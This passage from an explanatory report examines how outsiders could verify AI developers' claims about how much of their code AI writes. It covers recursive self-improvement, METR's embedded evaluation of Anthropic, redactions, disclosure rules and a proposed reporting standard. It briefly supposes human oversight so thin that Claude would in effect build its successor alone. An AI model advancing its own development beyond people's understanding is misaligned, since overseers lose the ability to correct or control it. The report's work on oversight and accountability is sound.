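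A company can face some of the risks of full automation while still far from reaching it. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report for missing the possibility of AI R&D accelerating substantially before AI had fully automated it. Epoch AI notes that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research speeds itself up dramatically, could begin before full automation.

The index might also fail to detect recursive self-improvement, because its task list is based on how people do research now. Epoch AI acknowledges that such a list would miss progress made in a very different way. It gives the example of writing memos to summarise findings, which AI systems could skip and still build a better model if they had other ways of sharing what they learned.

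Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents full automation as a goal to reach as fast as possible. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with systems that remain aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the uncertainty about alignment means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He was discussing proposed limits on how capable a model may become before its developer can understand and monitor it well enough.

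Human oversight could become very thin and still count in the index. If Claude led every task and people approved every result, the index would show 100% at level 4 and nothing at level 5. That would be a long way from recursive self-improvement if the people understood what they were approving and sometimes refused. If they approved everything because they could no longer follow the work, Claude would in effect be building its successor alone.

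## How far outsiders can check the figures

Outsiders can't recompute the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes or tell whether staff understand the changes they approve, because the records for both are inside the company. Readers therefore depend on what the developers choose to publish, and the figures serve as advertising for the coding agents those developers sell.

### What stands behind each statement

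The published claims differ greatly in how much checking probably preceded them and how much an error would cost. From weakest to strongest, they rank roughly as follows:

| Kind of source | Example | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in an interview | Amodei's "absolutely true" | The speaker's memory |
| Employee's post | Roon's 100% | Direct knowledge of one person's work |
| Spokesperson's range | 70% to 90% at Anthropic | Probably an internal check, but no published method |
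| Research post with a method note | More than 80% in May 2026 | A count, a definition and some known gaps |
| System card or risk report | A "large majority" in August 2026 | Formal review, sometimes by outsiders too |
| Share prospectus | More than 90% in September 2026 | Liability to investors |

Employees can report reliably on their own work, but not necessarily on their whole company's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that misconceptions convenient for Anthropic's leaders sometimes spread among its staff, and that the leaders don't always correct them. His examples concern the company's safety record rather than its code. But if he is right, several employees who give the same percentage may all be repeating one person's guess.

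Greenblatt believes "specific, precise, and non-speculative claims" in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. He doesn't list the mechanisms, but they presumably include more people reading the drafts and a permanent text that any employee can check against what they know.

The two Risk Reports from 2026 are a reasonable test of this view. METR reviewed the February report and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated R&D. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but admitted in the confidential version that AI might have. Neither case contradicts Greenblatt, who trusts only claims that aren't speculative, because both involve judgments about speed and risk. But his rule doesn't cover such judgments, which are much of what a reader wants from a risk report.

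It doesn't cover the August statement about code either, because "large majority" isn't precise. Anthropic had given more detail in June, in a less formal article that included a number and a footnote about what the number left out.

The figure in the prospectus is less well defined, because "contributions" is a vague term. Accounting firms audit the financial statements in a prospectus, but ordinarily not operating figures like this one. Anthropic has therefore published one figure that is fairly well defined and another that it has strong legal incentives to get right, but neither has both strengths.

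### What public repositories can show

Anyone can count the agent signatures on public commits. Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub in mid-2026, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web. That implies about 58 million public commits a week, out of the 275 million GitHub was handling. If the figures cover the same period, nearly four-fifths of commits were private. The 4.5% also covers programmers everywhere, most of whom don't work for Anthropic.

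The developers' own public repositories are more relevant. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line tool, for example, so an outsider can read its history. But Codex doesn't sign its commits, so a count of signatures might be near zero even if Codex had written every line. A company can also copy finished work from a private repository to a public one in a single commit, which hides how the work was done.

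Even if outsiders could count the public code perfectly, they would learn little about the rest. Suppose public repositories hold 2% of a company's merged lines and AI wrote 95% of those. AI's share for the whole company could then be anywhere from 1.9%, if it wrote none of the private code, to 99.9%, if it wrote all of it.

An outsider could narrow that range only by assuming that private code resembles public code, which it probably doesn't. A team that builds a coding agent is likely to use it more than most colleagues do, while the systems that train and serve models stay private. OpenAI's agents do badly at writing serving code, so results from a public tool could be very misleading about that code.

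### What a proper check would need

An evaluator who wanted to recompute a company's percentage would need several things that only insiders have:

- the agents' session logs, to compare with the merged lines
- the attribution program and its settings, such as how much a person can edit a line before the model loses credit
- the list of repositories counted, and of those left out
- the filter that identifies machine-generated files
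- the approval records, to find out which changes a person reviewed

With this access, the evaluator could check the figure quickly by drawing 700 merged lines at random from a month's work and establishing who wrote each one. At five minutes a line, this would take about 58 hours. If the true share were 80%, the sample's share would fall within about three percentage points of it 19 times out of 20.

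The evaluator would still have to decide how to count lines that a person and a model both worked on. The evaluator would also need to check that the list of repositories was complete, because a company could raise its percentage by leaving out a codebase where people still write much of the code. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A share of merged lines is easier to test repeatably than most measures of research.

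### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, in which Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They are to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training. In doing so, they might well look at how much code Claude writes, but Amodei didn't mention checking that figure.

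Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team was getting this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

METR had started a large assessment of Anthropic's AI R&D before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, with roughly fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them, according to Brinsa.

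An outside group has examined internal data on AI R&D at a leading developer, but it doesn't seem to have checked the share of code written by AI. Bot Mutiny lists the data as covering benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, adds measures of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Neither list includes merged lines of code, although "AI usage" could cover them.

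The publication rules have improved but still favor the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and they had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes. For the November assessment, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the assessment's findings depended on the missing material.

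METR used that right. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing it as information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive.

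That defense is plausible for details of how Anthropic trains its models. It would be much weaker for the share of merged code, because the company has already published that figure and confirming it would tell competitors very little.

Before the assessment appeared, Gyges argued that METR couldn't be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks accountants in that position would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but friendships are harder to rule out.

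In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's claims about both the speedup and the warning threshold. This is some evidence against the charge about METR's independence, since an evaluator protecting its friends would probably have avoided doing so. The staff shortage may also ease, as METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, whereas a bank can't refuse its supervisors access. If an evaluator found that a company's figure for the share of code written by AI was wrong, it could publish that finding only under terms the company had agreed to.

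Outside checks can also come too late to be much use. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated R&D 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November. Anthropic's code output per engineer grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, so a percentage verified after four months could be accurate for its date but no longer describe how the company works. The November assessment came out faster, a week after METR finished its work on site.

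Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, is also authorised to request an outside review of the Risk Report. It had not requested one when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, and he recommended that it do so next time.

### What companies have to disclose

Information about the automation of AI R&D comes almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases," according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET notes some early transparency mandates for developers of advanced AI, but none appears to require a developer to publish the share of its code that AI writes. A company can be punished under securities law for giving a misleading percentage in a prospectus, but the law doesn't require it to give one.

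Anthropic and other companies have also pledged voluntarily, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This could eventually lead to audited figures for code, but a pledge to work with auditors does not by itself commit the companies to having those figures audited.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for a legal duty, writing that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It plans to keep publishing its measurements even if no law requires it. On the forum LessWrong, a member of the OpenAI team behind the data asked other AI companies to release theirs.

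This would be a real improvement on executives' remarks, but progress toward recursive self-improvement can be measured in several ways. Under a loosely written rule, one company could report agent runtime and another lines of code. OpenAI's release didn't include the AI share of code, and its measures of agent use cover "most, but not all" of it. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, so its figures per researcher may not match those of a company with a narrower definition. It calls its measurements preliminary and hopes the field will agree on shared standards.

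*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI R&D is automated and how this affects progress and oversight. One is the capital share of AI R&D spending, roughly the part spent on things like computing power rather than people's pay. That share should rise if agents replaced researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it can't replace direct evidence about who does the work. However, it comes from financial records, which auditors already know how to check.

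Mowshowitz supports a more forceful suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence that METR had to leave out, but it would be a poor way to track a percentage that changes every month. Regular disclosure would be much better for that.

### A minimal disclosure

Greenblatt doesn't consider the AI share of code a great measure of automation. He still thinks the share of merged lines might be worth tracking, because it has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the overall speedup. For two companies' percentages to be comparable, each would have to publish at least six things:

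| Item | What the company would state |
|---|---|
| Code counted | The kinds of repositories included, and whether the total is added lines or all changed lines |
| Attribution rule | How it matches lines to a model, and who gets credit after an edit |
| Machine-generated files | Their share of the lines, and whether the total includes them |
| Period | The month or quarter covered, with earlier figures recalculated if the method changes |
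| Spread across teams | The AI share for a low, a middle and a high team, as well as the company |
| Human review | The share of changes merged without a person reviewing them |

Whether companies count machine-generated files can be enough to reverse a comparison between them. Suppose one company credits its model with 8 million of 10 million merged lines and reports 80%, while another leaves out machine-generated files and reports 85%. If the first company also disclosed that 1 million of its uncredited lines were machine-generated, readers could exclude them and recalculate its share as 8 million of 9 million, or 89%, which is higher than the second company's.

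Figures showing how the share of AI-written code varied across teams would have settled the argument over Amodei's "on many teams" without anyone having to interview employees. Figures on human review matter because two companies might both report that AI writes 90% of their code but take quite different risks, if one merges 5% of its changes without human review and the other merges 60%.

None of this should reveal much to competitors. A company could describe its repositories by type instead of naming secret projects, and publish percentages without the underlying line counts.

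A bigger problem is that people may change their behavior once a number is public. Engineers could have agents produce code nobody needs, or they could approve changes without reading them so that the changes count as reviewed. Companies could make these unread approvals easier to detect by also publishing how often reviewers ask for revisions.
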